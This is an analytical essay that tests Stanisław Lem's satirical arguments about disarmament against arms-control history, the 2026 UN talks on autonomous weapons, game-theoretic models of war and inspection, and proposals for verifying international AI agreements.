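Lem gives two reasons why arms agreements come too late. The first is that governments, generals and companies spend everything on new weapons out of fear, rather than by choice, because someone else might be first to find a decisive one. Talks can't calm this fear, because countries that offer to give up a weapon only convince the other side that they have a newer one "up their sleeve". The second is that if diplomats take longer to agree than engineers take to change the situation, every agreement is out of date on the day it is signed. Lem imagines the ancients debating a ban on Greek fire, the burning liquid of the Byzantine navy, until Berthold Schwarz arrives with gunpowder. Schwarz is a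 legendary monk usually placed in the 14th century, so the debate would have lasted about 700 years.

The arguments from fear and time are independent, so neither very quick talks nor complete trust between the two sides would overcome both.

### The fear of being second

Political scientists call Lem's first problem the security dilemma, a term that John Herz introduced in 1950. A country arms because it feels unsafe. Its neighbour can see the weapons but not the motive, so it arms too, and both end up poorer and no safer. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell describes a similar attitude in one camp of the current debate, which believes that security depends on having the latest weapons and that any legal or ethical norm that gets in the way needs reinterpreting.

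Suppose two countries each decide whether to build a new weapon. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them.

| | The other refrains | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| We refrain | 3 | 0 |
| We build | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a country values the outcome at 3 if neither side builds a new weapon, 2 if it alone builds one, 1 if both do, and 0 if only the other side does. If p is the probability that the other side refrains, refraining is worth 3p and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), so refraining is better when p is above 1/2. Now suppose the weapon is decisive, and facing it without one of your own is worth −10 instead of 0. Refraining is then better only when p is above 11/12, or about 92%. If each country is 80% sure that the other will refrain, both will leave an ordinary weapon alone but build the decisive one, although both would prefer that neither did.

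The dilemma depends largely on whether a weapon offers what Lem calls "the ultimate advantage", and few weapons do. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but could not use them to force the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe. But a government faces the dilemma even if it only believes that a weapon might be decisive. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Small drones are hard to tell apart in this way, since much the same machine can intercept a Shahed drone or bomb a trench.

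Lem's remark about the newer weapon is partly right, because an offer to scrap a missile can be evidence of a secret successor. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has such a successor. If a rival with a successor is twice as likely to offer to scrap the old missile as a rival without one, the offer raises that chance to 33%. The government has reason to be more suspicious, but the rival still probably has no successor.

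Something like this happened with biological weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and in 1972 the two superpowers signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, believed the Americans were cheating as well until he visited their old sites in 1991. Nixon did have something better in reserve, the nuclear arsenal, but everybody already knew about it.

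In December 1987, four years after the mock review came out, the superpowers also did what Lem had said they couldn't and signed a treaty under which they destroyed 2,692 missiles. These included the American medium-range missiles whose arrival had ended the Geneva talks in 1983. The treaty lasted until 2019. The fear was real, but it didn't stop the negotiators once the Soviet leadership had changed and both sides had accepted inspections.

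### A race between talks and inventions

Lem's second argument is easy to turn into a model. Let T be the number of years that talks take, and I the average number of years between innovations that change what the talks are about. If such innovations arrive at random, the chance that none arrives during the talks is

e^(−T/I)

The UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and are due to produce a draft by the end of 2028, about 14 years later. If decisive innovations arrive at random, once every six years on average, the chance that none arrives during the talks is e^(−14/6), or about 10%. If they arrived exactly every six years, there would be one in 2020 and another in 2026, and a draft that dealt with the weapons of 2014 would be two innovations out of date.

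Six years is a guess, and nobody knows how to measure I. Lem counts only innovations that "radically change the very situation under negotiation", which are much rarer than smaller changes. Soldiers in Ukraine change their radio frequencies within weeks, for example, but a ban on armed drones would apply on every frequency.

He also assumes that diplomats fix their subject on the first day. But they can revise the draft as they go, so only the time after the last major revision counts. If that time is two years, the chance rises to e^(−2/6), or about 72%.

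The most important assumption is that every decisive innovation escapes the agreement. This is plausible if the agreement names a device, and much less so if it restricts an effect or a use. Let q be the share of innovations that get round the text. The chance that the agreement still fits when the talks end is then

e^(−qT/I)

Lem in effect assumes that every innovation gets round the text of an agreement (q = 1). If only one in ten does (q = 0.1), there is still a 79% chance that none will do so during 14 years of talks.

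Some treaties did have the fault Lem describes. In 1899 a peace conference in The Hague banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened about 5,700 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. Because the gas came from cylinders rather than projectiles, Germany's defenders could argue that the attack did not break the ban.

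The first Soviet-American agreement on long-range missiles, known as SALT I, fits Lem's argument even better. Talks began in November 1969, and in 1970 the United States started to deploy missiles with three warheads each. The agreement of May 1972 froze the number of launchers but did not limit the number of warheads. The American stock of long-range warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

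Even an outdated ban can be worth having. If the ancients had banned Greek fire after gunpowder arrived, fewer sailors would have burned to death.

### Thirty days in three years

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which countries can add protocols on particular weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's members agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts on the subject. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) followed in 2017. The group produced eleven guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 it was asked to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An "instrument" can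 be a binding treaty or a list of recommendations, so ten years after agreeing to meet, the members still hadn't decided which of these they were drafting.

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had the same worry as Lem. In a March 2026 interview for *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026), he warned that if countries went on waiting, "we will be overtaken by technological developments." He also said that the talks would realistically miss the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline for a binding treaty.

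The talks could move faster, however. In den Bosch later reported, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the group had met formally for ten days a year, thirty days in all. Those meetings would have fit into six weeks of working days. There were also many informal consultations, and delegates need time to get instructions from home. But Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report vol 13 no 5* reports that the CCW's 2025 annual meeting, which the organizers had cut from three days to one, lasted 31 minutes.

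The group reached agreement on 4 September 2026, the last day of its mandate. A United Nations transcript records the chair suggesting that they "stop the clock" and meet again at half past seven. Diplomats use this practice when talks run late, so that an agreement reached after the deadline officially counts as meeting it.

### What the agreed definition covers

Paragraph 25 of the group's report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". Together they must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In den Bosch stated for the record that only this capability counts, regardless of what the designers intended or what the system mainly does.

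He also explained that a weapon can fall outside the definition if officers pick out a particular enemy formation for it to attack, but not if they specify only a class of targets and the system decides which ones to attack. By this test the Israeli Harpy, which dives on any radar that matches its target description, seems to be a lethal autonomous weapon system, since the attack can kill the radar's crew. The five drones that hit an old tank in Maryland would not be, as long as they can't also choose targets for themselves.

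This wording answers Lem's second argument well. It names no device, so it would apply to a drone built in 2040 or to a synsect. Robert in den Bosch told delegates that the group wanted it to stand the test of time, and the American delegation praised its flexibility.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari describes a drawback of flexible wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The previous winter's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), required the parts to be "functionally integrated". That would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The newer phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and the combination can change from one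 attack to the next. Sari concludes that nobody can always say in advance which parts make up the weapon. Yet many countries have a legal duty to review new weapons before using them, and a combination that exists for only a few minutes is hard to review. In den Bosch, however, thought the old and new wordings meant the same thing.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out that an earlier draft of the text would not have covered one important innovation, AI systems that recommend targets for people to approve, such as those Israel reportedly used in Gaza. The final version seems to have the same gap. When the talks began in 2014, delegates mostly discussed robots that would fire on their own. By the time they had defined such a weapon, armies were using software to draw up target lists. This is the best evidence for Lem's argument in the history of the talks.

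The group also failed to settle what happens when a weapon changes after its legal review, which the United States and France both listed among the unfinished topics. The question would matter little for a tank, but new software can quickly give a drone different abilities. The delegates therefore left out one of the provisions that would do most to keep the rules up to date.

Brazil complained that the final week's changes also removed any mention of reliability, predictability or traceability, which every earlier version had included, and weakened the language on prohibitions. Austria blamed a few delegations for bringing fundamental changes at the last minute. Turkey accepted the result on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations and would not become the basis for a treaty.

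### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

The next decision belonged to the CCW's review conference in November. Three weeks earlier, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The resolution left open whether the result should be binding, which helps explain the size of the majority. Fewer states supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one. Jurist cites the Stop Killer Robots coalition's count of 98.

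Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It maintains that the existing laws of war already apply, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. The United States wants voluntary norms. In September its delegates asked for several more years of meetings and exchanges of national practice, so that experts could work out in detail how existing law applies. The request has some merit because the legal questions are hard, but the extra time also suits a country that is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

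On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They proposed 25 days of negotiations and a finished draft in 2027. Stop Killer Robots also wanted a strict one-year deadline. In September, Panama had suggested that the group meet for at most five days a year if it was only going to repeat its old discussions.

China and India gave general support to further work but did not demand a treaty. Singapore argued that a binding agreement would hardly be effective if the countries with the most advanced weapons did not join.

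The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings before the conference ended on 21 November. The members gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, considered this a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty, and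 Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "watered-down".

In Lem's model, T is simply how long talks take, but in Geneva the countries with the most to lose from a treaty can make T as long as they like. Some of these countries also shorten I. His two arguments are therefore connected, because governments that fear falling behind have a reason to keep the talks slow, and slow talks give everyone time to build the weapons that the others fear.

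A group of countries could write a treaty outside the CCW, without the opponents, and this can be very quick. In October 1996, after the CCW had failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, Canada invited other governments to negotiate a ban separately, and they signed a treaty fourteen months later. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Several European members have recently withdrawn because they feel threatened by Russia, and their withdrawals support Singapore's point.

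### Lasers and poison gas

Two bans show that diplomats can sometimes act in time. Sweden began pressing for a ban on blinding lasers in 1986. Several countries were working on such weapons, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering one at arms fairs, but no army had used them widely. The United States resisted a ban until shortly before the CCW's members adopted one in October 1995. It applies to lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and still allows rangefinders, target markers and lasers that only dazzle.

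Negotiators in Geneva were working on the Chemical Weapons Convention while Lem was writing the mock review. They finished the convention in 1992. It defines every toxic chemical as a weapon unless somebody has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and in an amount that suits that purpose. Because this definition doesn't rely on a list of poisons, it closed the kind of loophole that Germany had used at Ypres. It also covered the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed partly, it seems, to avoid lists of controlled substances. The lists that guide inspectors lagged behind and included Novichoks only from 2020, two years after the poisonings in Salisbury, England.

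| Agreement | Time to reach it | What it restricts | Did a new weapon get round it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague gas declaration, 1899 | 10 weeks | gas in projectiles | yes, cylinders |
| SALT I, 1972 | 2½ years | number of launchers | yes, multiple warheads |
| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | 9 years | lasers meant to blind permanently | not so far |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1992 | 12 years | any chemical meant to poison people | not so far |

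Only the quick agreements failed in the way Lem predicted. Four hand-picked examples can't establish a rule, but they suggest that wording matters more than speed. Good wording doesn't ensure that states comply. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and its forces later used chlorine as a weapon. Even so, by 2023 the members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

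The bans on gas and blinding weapons had advantages that a treaty on autonomous weapons would lack. Armies gave up little, because gas works poorly against soldiers with masks and suits, and soldiers have many ways to stop an enemy without blinding him. A treaty on autonomous weapons would require armies to give up something that works and is improving. The banned weapons also cause injuries that a doctor can recognize, whereas a person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone. The two drones may differ by only a few lines of software, which somebody can change after an inspector has left.

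Public revulsion is the one advantage that efforts to control autonomous weapons share with efforts to control poison gas. Løvold cites a survey, conducted for the Future of Life Institute, in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The institute is a campaign group, however, and few people will tell a pollster that they favour uncontrolled weapons. Even with public disgust at gas, a working treaty took decades.

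Narrower rules have better prospects. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't need a treaty, and the rule applies to any computer, including those not yet built. They also gave up almost nothing by agreeing, because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

### The proof nobody has seen

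Lem's narrator claims to have seen a mathematical model, "the so-called general theory of conflicts", which proves that disarmament is impossible. He doesn't show it. A real theory of this kind existed long before he wrote. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, published equations for arms races in the 1930s. If x is one country's military spending and y is its rival's, then

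dx/dt = ky − ax + g

where k measures fear of the rival, a the burden of one's own spending, and g old grievances. The rival has an equation of the same form. If both countries have the same values and start at the same level, spending grows without limit when k is at least as large as a. When a is larger, it settles at g/(a − k). With a grievance of $1 billion a year, a = 0.4 and k = 0.3, each country ends up spending $10 billion. If fear falls to 0.15, the figure is $4 billion, and if g is negative, because goodwill outweighs the grievances, both can disarm completely. Richardson's equations are too simple to predict much, but they allow for disarmament as easily as for a runaway race.

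Lem's proof describes a real tendency, but it fails as a law because his conclusion follows only if talks are slower than invention and every invention falls outside the agreement. The tendency is strongest for weapons that are useful, quick to change and easy to disguise. Autonomous weapons are all three, so the draft due in 2028 will probably be weaker than most countries want and may well omit some important weapon that nobody has thought of yet.

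Lem is satirizing the confidence of the narrator's proof that disarmament is impossible. Two paragraphs later, the world powers sign an agreement. Its terms, which Lem saved for *Peace on Earth*, avoid the problem of pace entirely. The powers send all their weapons to the Moon, so they don't have to list the ones they are giving up or guess what engineers will think of next.

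## Moving the arms race to the Moon

Lem's treaty lets every government go on arming as fast as it likes, provided that it does so on the Moon. Tichy recalls the terms of this Geneva Agreement during a flight over the Pacific. They come to six rules:

1. Each country gets its own sector of the Moon, and the superpowers get the largest ones.
2. Parity governs what countries land there, and international commissions watch the transport.
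3. Once the weapons programmes are running, they improve themselves without instructions from Earth.
4. After that, no person or probe may enter, not even one sent by the Lunar Agency.
5. Two belts of surveillance machines, both independent of Earth, guard the sectors and raise the alarm if anything crosses a border.
6. A government that wants to go to war has to apply openly to the Lunar Agency before its weapons can return.

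Each country programs its own machines, and its generals and scientists may come along to check that they arrive in working order. Everyone must then leave together. They leave behind two computers surrounded by factories. One computer designs weapons and the other looks for ways to defeat them, like a chess program playing against itself, except that the pieces and the board can change too. The factories build the designs that survive, and the resulting weapons fight real battles inside the sector. Each government must decide beforehand when production will start. Waiting longer gives it better weapons but leaves it defenceless in the meantime.

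Parity therefore holds only on the day of landing. If one sector's weapons improve by 10% a year and another's by 12%, the second arsenal will be about two and a half times as good as the first after fifty years.

The rule requiring open application is the most sensible one. In 1983 a missile could reach the other superpower in half an hour. The Apollo astronauts took about three days to reach the Moon. If weapons take as long to come back, a threatened country has time to send for its own, which makes a surprise attack very difficult as long as nobody has kept weapons on Earth.

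Lem doesn't explain how anyone would check this, and it would be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. Ten hidden missiles could decide a war if the other side has none, though they hardly matter when both sides have thousands. Countries could also start building weapons again. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1962 that a disarmed world could still have wars, which would begin with a race to rearm, and that the danger depends on how much of an advantage a small lead in that race gives.

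### Why the powers signed

In the novel, Tichy remembers that after decades of failed talks, the politicians and generals ignored scientific arguments too. They gave in and signed because the arms race was ruining them, not out of goodwill, and even a fool could see that a country could destroy itself through military spending without fighting a war.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from the same waste. By their figures, the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of world output. Because this spending often gives rivals so little advantage over each other, there should nearly always be a deal that leaves both better off. Coe and Vaynman try to explain why rivals so rarely make one.

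Weapons cost nothing on the Moon, because sunlight provides the energy and the raw materials come from the ground. The Agency's director boasts to Tichy that the treaty has made four impossible things possible, including an arms race alongside complete disarmament and arming at top speed for free. Tichy finds the scheme absurd. He thinks an arsenal of unknown strength is useless in politics, so the powers might as well have disarmed without involving the Moon. But a government that would never agree to be defenceless may agree to keep its weapons on the Moon, which saves nearly as much money as disarming.

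Moving weapons to the Moon would be expensive. The American company Astrobotic has advertised a price of $1.2 million for each kilogram it lands there, so delivering a 60-tonne tank would cost $72 billion. Countries could afford the scheme only if they sent a few machines that built the rest, as they do in the novel. But if high prices were what finally stopped governments from arming, then once weapons were free, only a shortage of metal could limit the arms race. Tichy hopes that such a shortage will help, since the Moon has no lodes of ore. Its soil does contain plenty of iron, aluminium and titanium, although separating them from oxygen takes a lot of energy.

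### The doctrine of ignorance

The treaty is supposed to keep the peace through what Lem calls the doctrine of ignorance. No government may know how its lunar weapons compare with those of others. The argument has five steps:

1. The weapons on the Moon develop by evolution.
2. Nobody can foresee the course of evolution, and nobody is allowed to look.
3. So no government knows how strong it is compared with its rivals.
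4. So no government can count on victory.
5. So no government will risk a war.

Tichy spots a loophole in the second step. A country could secretly build an exact copy of its lunar computers on Earth and watch the copy. The director replies that the Agency has tried this with identical computers running identical programs, and they all developed differently. He compares the plan to trying to predict a chess tournament between a hundred computers in Moscow by playing the same tournament in New York.

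The comparison weakens his argument, because it is easy to predict which chess program will win even though nobody can predict its moves. If one program usually beats another in three games out of four, it will almost certainly win a hundred-game match. Similarly, a government that ran its lunar program a thousand times on Earth would learn how good the results usually were, though not what was on the Moon.

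Biologists have found a similar mixture of the predictable and the unpredictable. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the same bacterium in identical flasks. All twelve evolved to grow faster in much the same way. Only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after some 31,000 generations, although every flask had contained citrate from the beginning. If lunar weapons evolve like this, governments could estimate their steady progress quite well and would mainly be unaware of the rare leaps. Those leaps might decide a war, though, so this part of the doctrine is at least half right.

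The last step is weaker, because governments do start wars they aren't sure of winning. When Japan decided to attack Russia in 1904, its army's chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty.

### When ignorance keeps the peace

The Japanese example comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight when war harms both sides. Whatever the outcome, both would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand without fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what prevented the agreement.

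His theory gives a precise test of the doctrine of ignorance. Two countries dispute a prize worth 1, such as a province, which they can divide in any proportion. Country A thinks it would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost it a. Fighting is then worth p − a to A, so it will accept any larger share in a peaceful settlement. Country B thinks that it would win with probability r, at a cost of b, so it will accept any share above r − b. The prize is too small to satisfy both if these two amounts add up to more than 1, which means that war becomes possible when

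p + r > 1 + a + b

The table shows what happens if the war would cost the two countries 0.3 in total, so that the limit is 1.3.

| What the governments believe | A's estimate | B's estimate | Sum | Is there a deal both prefer to war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows anything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | yes |
| Both are optimistic | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | no |
| A has secretly looked, B knows nothing | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | no |
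| Both have looked | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | yes |

The doctrine deters war if both governments respond to ignorance by assuming that their chances are even, but not if each thinks that its own engineers are probably better. Neither government can find out that it is wrong, because nobody is allowed to check what is happening on the Moon.

Fearon gives a reason to expect the better outcome: perfectly rational people with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so two governments that know equally little shouldn't disagree. He thinks rational governments disagree because each has private information. In 1904 the Russians were almost certain they would beat Japan, partly because they didn't know how good the Japanese army had become. The Japanese knew how good their army was, and their spies had told them a great deal about the Russians. They couldn't just announce their strength,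 because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them.

Lunar secrecy removes the most important kind of private information, the performance of the weapons. But each government still knows what it put into its own program and can test copies of it on Earth, while it doesn't have its rival's program. Governments also aren't perfectly rational. In war games that Dominic Johnson and colleagues reported in 2006, players generally expected to do better than they did, and the most overconfident were the most likely to attack.

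Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, dispute a proof by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay that mutual optimism can't cause a war between rational governments. Roughly, if government A sees that government B is willing to fight, A should conclude that B knows something encouraging and become less confident itself. B should reason the same way, and one of them will back down. Slantchev and Tarar object that the proof assumes either side can impose peace on an opponent who prefers war, which is seldom true. On the Moon, A would also learn little from B's confidence, because B has no more access to the weapons than A has.

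The row in which only A has looked shows why the Lunar Agency is so afraid of its own scout. One country with a secret report is more dangerous than two countries with no report or two that have both read it. If the report were public, B would know that it was weak and would give up most of the prize, which would be unfair to B but less destructive than fighting. So the peace requires everyone to know roughly the same amount. Ignorance is only one way to achieve that, and it is fragile because every government gains by being the first to cheat.

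Ignorance also removes one motive for preventive war. Fearon argues that a declining country may attack a rising one because the rising one can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. If no one can tell who is rising, no one has this reason to attack early. But the doctrine doesn't help when one country underestimates another's willingness to fight. In Fearon's theory, this can cause a war even when the two countries agree completely about their relative strength.

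The damage a war would do matters more than any of this. If the damage to each side were 0.6, the limit would rise to 2.2. The two estimates can never add up to more than 2, so even two governments certain of victory would prefer a deal. Nuclear weapons had this effect in 1983, when each superpower knew quite well what the other could do. The Geneva Agreement makes the weapons unknown, and therefore the damage too. A government that overestimates its chance of winning will probably underestimate the damage.

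### Guards for the guards

The experts in the novel know from the start that everything depends on the surveillance machines. They expect each country's programmers to try to neutralize these machines, either by attacking them or, more cleverly, by getting into their communications and sending false reports to Earth. A second system could watch the first for tampering, but then a third would have to watch the second, and so on without end. Tichy says the Agency solved this "quite simply" with its two belts. The inner belt guards the sectors, and the outer belt guards the inner belt.

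The problem isn't solved, because nothing guards the outer belt. The Agency stops at two belts and asks everyone to trust whoever built the machines. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how badly such trust can go wrong. A compiler is a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a computer can run. Thompson showed how to alter one so that it would add a secret way in to a login program, and would also add the same alteration to every new version of itself. He could then delete all trace of the trick from the text that programmers read, so an inspector who read every line would find nothing.

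The guards are also supposed to stay the same for a hundred years, while the weapons they watch keep changing. If the weapons stayed the same too, and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past the guards each year, the chance of a breach in a century would be only 1%. But if evolution doubled the yearly chance every ten years, the chance of a breach in a century would rise to about 65%, with most of the danger in the last two decades. Guards that evolved could keep up, but then people would have to worry about how the guards were changing.

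Two real projects found better answers to parts of this problem. In the 1970s and 1980s, American engineers worked on earthquake sensors that could sit in the Soviet Union and detect secret nuclear tests. The Americans had to be sure that nobody had altered the readings, and the Soviets had to be able to check that the sensors sent nothing else. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on a design that sent the readings unencrypted with a digital signature only the sealed sensor could produce, so both sides could read the data and neither could forge it. Simmons then discovered that a signature could itself hide a short secret message, so the Soviets still couldn't be sure the sensors sent only the readings.

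The network that now monitors the world for nuclear tests, with more than 300 stations, sends its data to every member country, so a government that doubts the network's experts can have its own scientists check the recordings. The Lunar Agency could have shared its reports from the borders in the same way, since they contain no information about the weapons inside, and this would have made them harder to falsify.

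The director also inadvertently reveals a problem unrelated to the belts. He is certain that each sector watches the others and reacts to what it finds. If so, the machines have information that the treaty forbids their owners to have.

### Fear of the weapons themselves

For a while, probes appear near the Moon and governments accuse each other of sending them, although nobody can prove where they come from. People are relieved when the probes stop appearing. But the guards report only that no weapon has crossed a border, and people begin to wonder whether the weapons have joined forces against the Earth. Weapons in different sectors might be signalling to each other through tremors disguised as natural moonquakes. Some scientists find that the tremors are becoming more frequent, and others search them for codes.

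The machines would gain nothing by attacking, but Tichy observes that evolution also produces cancer, which gains nothing by killing its host. The Agency announces that the odds of an invasion are one in two hundred million. Nobody believes this figure, and they are right not to, because the Agency has no data from which to calculate it. NASA's managers made a similar mistake before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, when they put the chance of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000. Working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

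The treaty cannot relieve this new fear, because it was designed for governments that feared one another and needed to know only that the borders were quiet. People who fear the weapons themselves need to know what they are, which the doctrine of ignorance forbids. Agency spokesmen explain that no inspection could exclude espionage, but after long negotiations the governments permit one anyway. When the landers vanish without sending back a picture, the public grows more frightened. Their silence would be equally likely whether the weapons were hostile or were only defending their sector as programmed.

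### Inspectors and spies

Coe and Vaynman consider this conflict the main reason that arms control is so rare. An agreement requires monitoring that reveals enough to catch a cheat, but not so much that the other side could use the information to win a war. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two sides won't reach an agreement.

A simplified version of their model shows where the first requirement comes from. If a country would gain G by cheating successfully and lose L by getting caught, it will comply only when the probability d of catching it is high enough:

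d > G / (G + L)

If secret weapons would be worth three times as much as the punishment would cost, d has to be above 75%. Inspectors might need to visit sixty bases to reach that level, but the country can safely show them only twenty. Both governments could then want an agreement and still be unable to make one. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed no other secrets, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because a country could let inspectors see everything.

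They use this to explain why countries limited some weapons between the world wars and not others. A battleship takes years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count the ships without the need for inspectors. The naval powers signed treaties limiting them in the 1920s and 1930s. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections inside factories, because a factory could switch from civilian to military planes. The British government feared inspectors would find that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. France, which was counting on British help against Germany, might then have learned how little help Britain could give.

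Iraq is their most tragic case. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but he went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons was also responsible for protecting him, and inspectors wanted to search some of the palaces where he lived. He had reason to be suspicious, because the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Washington took his resistance as a sign that he was still hiding something, and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without this trade-off. That is probably too confident, because some American officials had wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons, but the trade-off does explain why he obstructed inspectors even though he had no such weapons.

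The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles succeeded partly because its negotiators found a way to verify compliance while limiting what inspectors could learn. The United States had first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The final treaty gave American inspectors continuous access to only one missile factory. A sensor there could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing details of other missiles made there.

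A sensor like that would be little use on the Moon. Its designers relied on knowing what the banned missile looked like, and nobody knows that about a lunar weapon. As long as people feared only each other, the Geneva Agreement avoided the trade-off. It permits everything inside the sectors, so there was nothing in them to verify. Enforcement was about as easy as counting battleships, because the guards only had to watch the sector borders.

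An impartial third party such as the Lunar Agency could in principle do the inspecting and report only whether a country was complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust it to be honest and to keep out spies. In the novel, a professor named Lax-Gugliborc takes Tichy into a cage shielded against listening devices and warns him that the Agency, though international, can't hire angels, and that its staff represent different interests. He suspects that certain governments are spreading fear of an invasion to create an excuse for ending the doctrine of ignorance. Some fifteen years after Lem wrote the novel, UN inspectors in Iraq had a similar problem with spying by the CIA.

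### The real law of the Moon

Nearly every part of the Geneva Agreement would have broken international law. Lem's powers divide up the Moon, test every type of weapon there and let nobody visit. Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty allows countries to use the Moon only for peaceful purposes and forbids military bases, manoeuvres and tests of any type of weapon there. Other articles forbid countries to claim territory and require them to open their lunar stations to visitors from other member countries, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice.

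The ban has large gaps away from the Moon. Countries may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, but the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that they may send missiles with such warheads through space. The article doesn't mention conventional weapons in orbit, although some analysts read the treaty's emphasis on peaceful purposes as covering them. The 1979 *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* repeats the ban on bases and tests and adds one on threatening the Earth from the Moon, which would have applied to Lem's arsenals. Fewer than twenty countries have joined it, and the United States, Russia and China aren't among them.

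As with the later ban on weather weapons, the superpowers gave up very little by accepting Article IV. In 1959 the US Army drew up plans for a lunar outpost with twelve soldiers, but a missile launched from there would have taken days to reach Earth. The Moon attracts Lem's governments because it is too far away to be of much use in a war, which is also why it didn't attract real ones.

### Checking a computer without reading it

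Researchers trying to make international limits on AI possible face the same conflict between transparency and security. A rival might want proof that a country isn't training a forbidden model, but the files that would prove it also contain the model the country is actually training, which anyone given the files could copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks that could back each other up, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and ways for employees to report violations.

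One of the earlier proposals it discusses, by Yonadav Shavit in 2023, relies on the chips that large AI models need. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on, a short code that changes if the model changes. The developer would keep records of the training so that an inspector could rerun a small part of it and check that the result matched the fingerprint. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a forbidden project used 1,000 of a country's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Someone would also have to keep track of where the chips went, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

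The rerun still has to take place on some machine, and that machine would have access to the developer's secrets. One possible solution from cryptography is a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that it had followed the rules while keeping the model private. But according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, these proofs still took an enormous amount of extra computing in early 2025, and they didn't hide the model's basic design.

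The same work considers confidential computing more promising. A chip runs a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read, then signs a statement identifying the program. This works like Simmons's earthquake sensor and has the same weakness, because both sides have to trust whoever made the chip. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the American company Nvidia to explain whether chips it sold in China had hidden ways in. Nvidia denied it, but a government deciding whether to trust such chips with its secrets can't rely much on a denial.

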